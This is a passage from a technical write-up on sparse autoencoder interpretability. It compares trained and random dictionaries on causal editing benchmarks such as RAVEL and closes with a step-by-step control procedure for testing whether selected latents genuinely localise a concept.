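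By that calculation, a close match with a single latent is very unlikely, but training can still change a latent a lot within the limit. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees. It then has a component of length 0.6 at right angles to its starting direction, and training can point that component at any concept. A component of 0.6 is much larger than the cosine similarity between two random directions in 2,304 dimensions, which is typically only about 0.02.

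A group of latents can align with a concept more closely than its individual members do. Suppose ten equally active latents each have a component of 0.6 along a concept and 0.8 along a different random direction unrelated to it. The concept components add up to 6, while the random components partly cancel and have a combined length of about 2.5. The sum has a cosine similarity of about 0.92 with the concept, so a search that can select ten latents could swap this concept almost cleanly.

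Results under tighter limits support this explanation. As the minimum similarity to the random start rose from 0.8 to 0.9 to 0.95, the causal editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.71 to 0.68. It was only about 0.55 when the decoder could not move at all, so much of the benefit seems to come from small movements away from the random start.

Trained dictionaries also stay closer to their starting directions than one might expect. After 10% of training, one SAE had reached an explained variance of 0.82, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most of its decoder directions still had a cosine similarity of around 0.8 with their starting directions. So the soft-frozen decoder may resemble a trained dictionary more than a random one. This is also a problem for the proposal, because it suggests each trained latent may contain a large random component, which would fit the evidence that dictionaries from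 different seeds share few latents.

The difference between 0.73 and 0.72 is also estimated imprecisely. With three seeds each and standard deviations of 0.04 and 0.05, its 95% interval is roughly ±0.10, so the soft-frozen decoder could be noticeably better or worse than the trained one.

The experiment shows that a good RAVEL score is not enough to identify individual latents as features of the model. A selected group of latents may together push the activation in the right direction even if each one points mostly somewhere else. This matters for a researcher who labels one latent "country", though it may not matter for someone who only wants to change the model's answer.

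Random dictionaries sometimes perform poorly. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used SAE latents to match related terms, for example between biomedical vocabularies. A random dictionary with the same number of features (131,072) and the same sparsity did worse than the plain activations on every task, and much worse than the trained SAE. The study involved no interventions, but it shows that a test can clearly distinguish learned features from random ones.

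### Replacing the encoder or the decoder

Korznikov and colleagues kept part of each SAE random and trained the rest, so the encoder could learn to use random directions well. In *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) instead replaced parts of a trained SAE (16,384 latents, layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B) without retraining it. They estimated each latent's effect on the output with attribution patching, set a threshold that the top 2% of the trained SAE's latents passed, and counted how many latents in the altered versions passed it.

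| Version | Latents above the threshold |
|---|---|
| Trained SAE | 328 |
| Random decoder | 225 |
| Decoder directions shuffled among latents | 170 |
| Random encoder | 3,040 |

With random write directions, 69% as many latents passed as with the trained dictionary. A random encoder produced more than nine times as many as the trained one, because it made nearly all 16,384 latents fire. Finding latents with an estimated effect on the output is therefore not evidence that the dictionary contains the model's features.

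Sarkar and Deka conclude that the trained encoder mainly suppresses latents and does not select features. The experiment cannot separate these two roles, because the random encoder was far less sparse than the trained one. A random encoder that kept only the few strongest latents on each token would be a fairer comparison.

They also ran a synthetic test in which no latent matched a causal direction, even at a cosine similarity threshold of 0.3. This result deserves little weight because the test used 64 dimensions, where about four of 500 random directions should be at least that similar to any given direction. Finding no matches suggests that the test considered very few latents or had an error.

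Sarkar and Deka's comparison of dictionary sizes is more useful for designing controls. When the dictionary grew from 16,384 latents to about a million, the number that ever fired rose by a factor of 15.6, but the number with an effect above the threshold rose by a factor of only 4.35. The share of firing latents with a sizeable effect fell from 2.1% to 0.6%. A random set is therefore likely to have a smaller effect in a larger dictionary, so outperforming it is weaker evidence unless the researcher matches the random latents for activity and size of change. The growth in latents above the threshold depends on the threshold. With much looser thresholds it was 12 to 21 times, which failed a check that Sarkar and Deka had specified in advance.

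### How much a RAVEL score can settle

Small differences between a trained dictionary and a random one matter only if the benchmark can measure them. Chanin ran RAVEL five times on the same public dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, changing only the random seed of the evaluation. The disentangle score averaged 0.706 with a standard deviation of 0.001. The *Cause* score on its own was much noisier, with a standard deviation of 0.019. Chanin calculates the smallest difference that two single runs can reliably detect as

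$$|\Delta|^{*} = t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\,\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s,$$

where *s* is the standard deviation over the five runs. The result is about 0.004 for the disentangle score and 0.075 for *Cause*.

These thresholds apply to repeated tests of one fixed dictionary and do not include the variation between newly trained dictionaries, which was around 0.05 in Korznikov and colleagues' main comparison. The difference between 0.728 and 0.720 would count as reliable by Chanin's threshold, but it is far too small to be meaningful given the variation between training seeds.

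A repeatable score can also measure the wrong thing. To test another benchmark, the removal of spurious correlations, Chanin built an artificial dictionary that contained the true features exactly, and 11 of the 35 trained SAEs ranked above it. RAVEL has not had a comparable test because it needs a real language model, whose true features are unknown. The disentangle score separated similar dictionaries better than most measures in the audit, but Korznikov and colleagues' results show that it can be high even for a dictionary whose directions have barely moved from random ones.

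### A control procedure

The controls work best on a final selection, so the researcher should first fix the *K* chosen latents and set aside fresh prompts. The researcher should also report *Cause* and *Iso* separately, because a random set of latents can get a respectable average of the two by changing nothing. The following steps then test different explanations for a good score.

1. Copy the whole activation vector from the source to the base. If this does not change the answer but the selected latents do, they may be activating a dormant pathway, and in an MLP layer the researcher should run the rowspace test. If the whole vector works but swapping every latent does not, the dictionary has lost the variable in its reconstruction error.

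2. Swap random sets of *K* latents. These should come from the same dictionary, differ between base and source about as often as the selected ones, and change the activation by a similar amount. If *b* of *R* random sets score at least as high as the selected set, the *p*-value is (*b* + 1)/(*R* + 1). With 20 sets it cannot fall below 0.048, so 99 or more are preferable. If random sets do as well, the score gives no reason to single out the selected latents. The information may be spread over many latents, or the task may be too easy.

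3. Repeat the whole search on a random dictionary of the same size and sparsity, including the training of the mask. The frozen decoder is the cleanest version, and the soft-frozen one shows how much a little learning adds. If the random dictionary does as well, the variable may still be present at this site, but the result does not support the trained latents as its units. If the random dictionary does worse, the researcher should check that its poorer reconstruction is not the reason.

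4. Search over neurons, and run DAS, with *K* dimensions each. If *K* neurons do as well as *K* latents, the dictionary has not improved the localisation, although its latents may be easier to interpret. If DAS does much better on fresh prompts, the dictionary may lack the variable, or DAS may have found a spurious direction. The whole-vector swap and a random subspace of the same size help to decide between these. If DAS fails too, the hypothesis or the choice of site is probably wrong.

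5. Test new entities, new templates and pairs that separate correlated concepts. Failure on new cities suggests overfitting. Failure on new templates suggests that the latents respond to particular wording. If the selection fails only when country and language vary separately, it probably carries the wrong concept or a mixture of both.

6. Repeat the search on a dictionary trained from a different seed, and compare the total change from each selection, as described earlier. If the two changes disagree, the finding depends on one training run of the SAE, and the researcher should not present it as a property of the language model.
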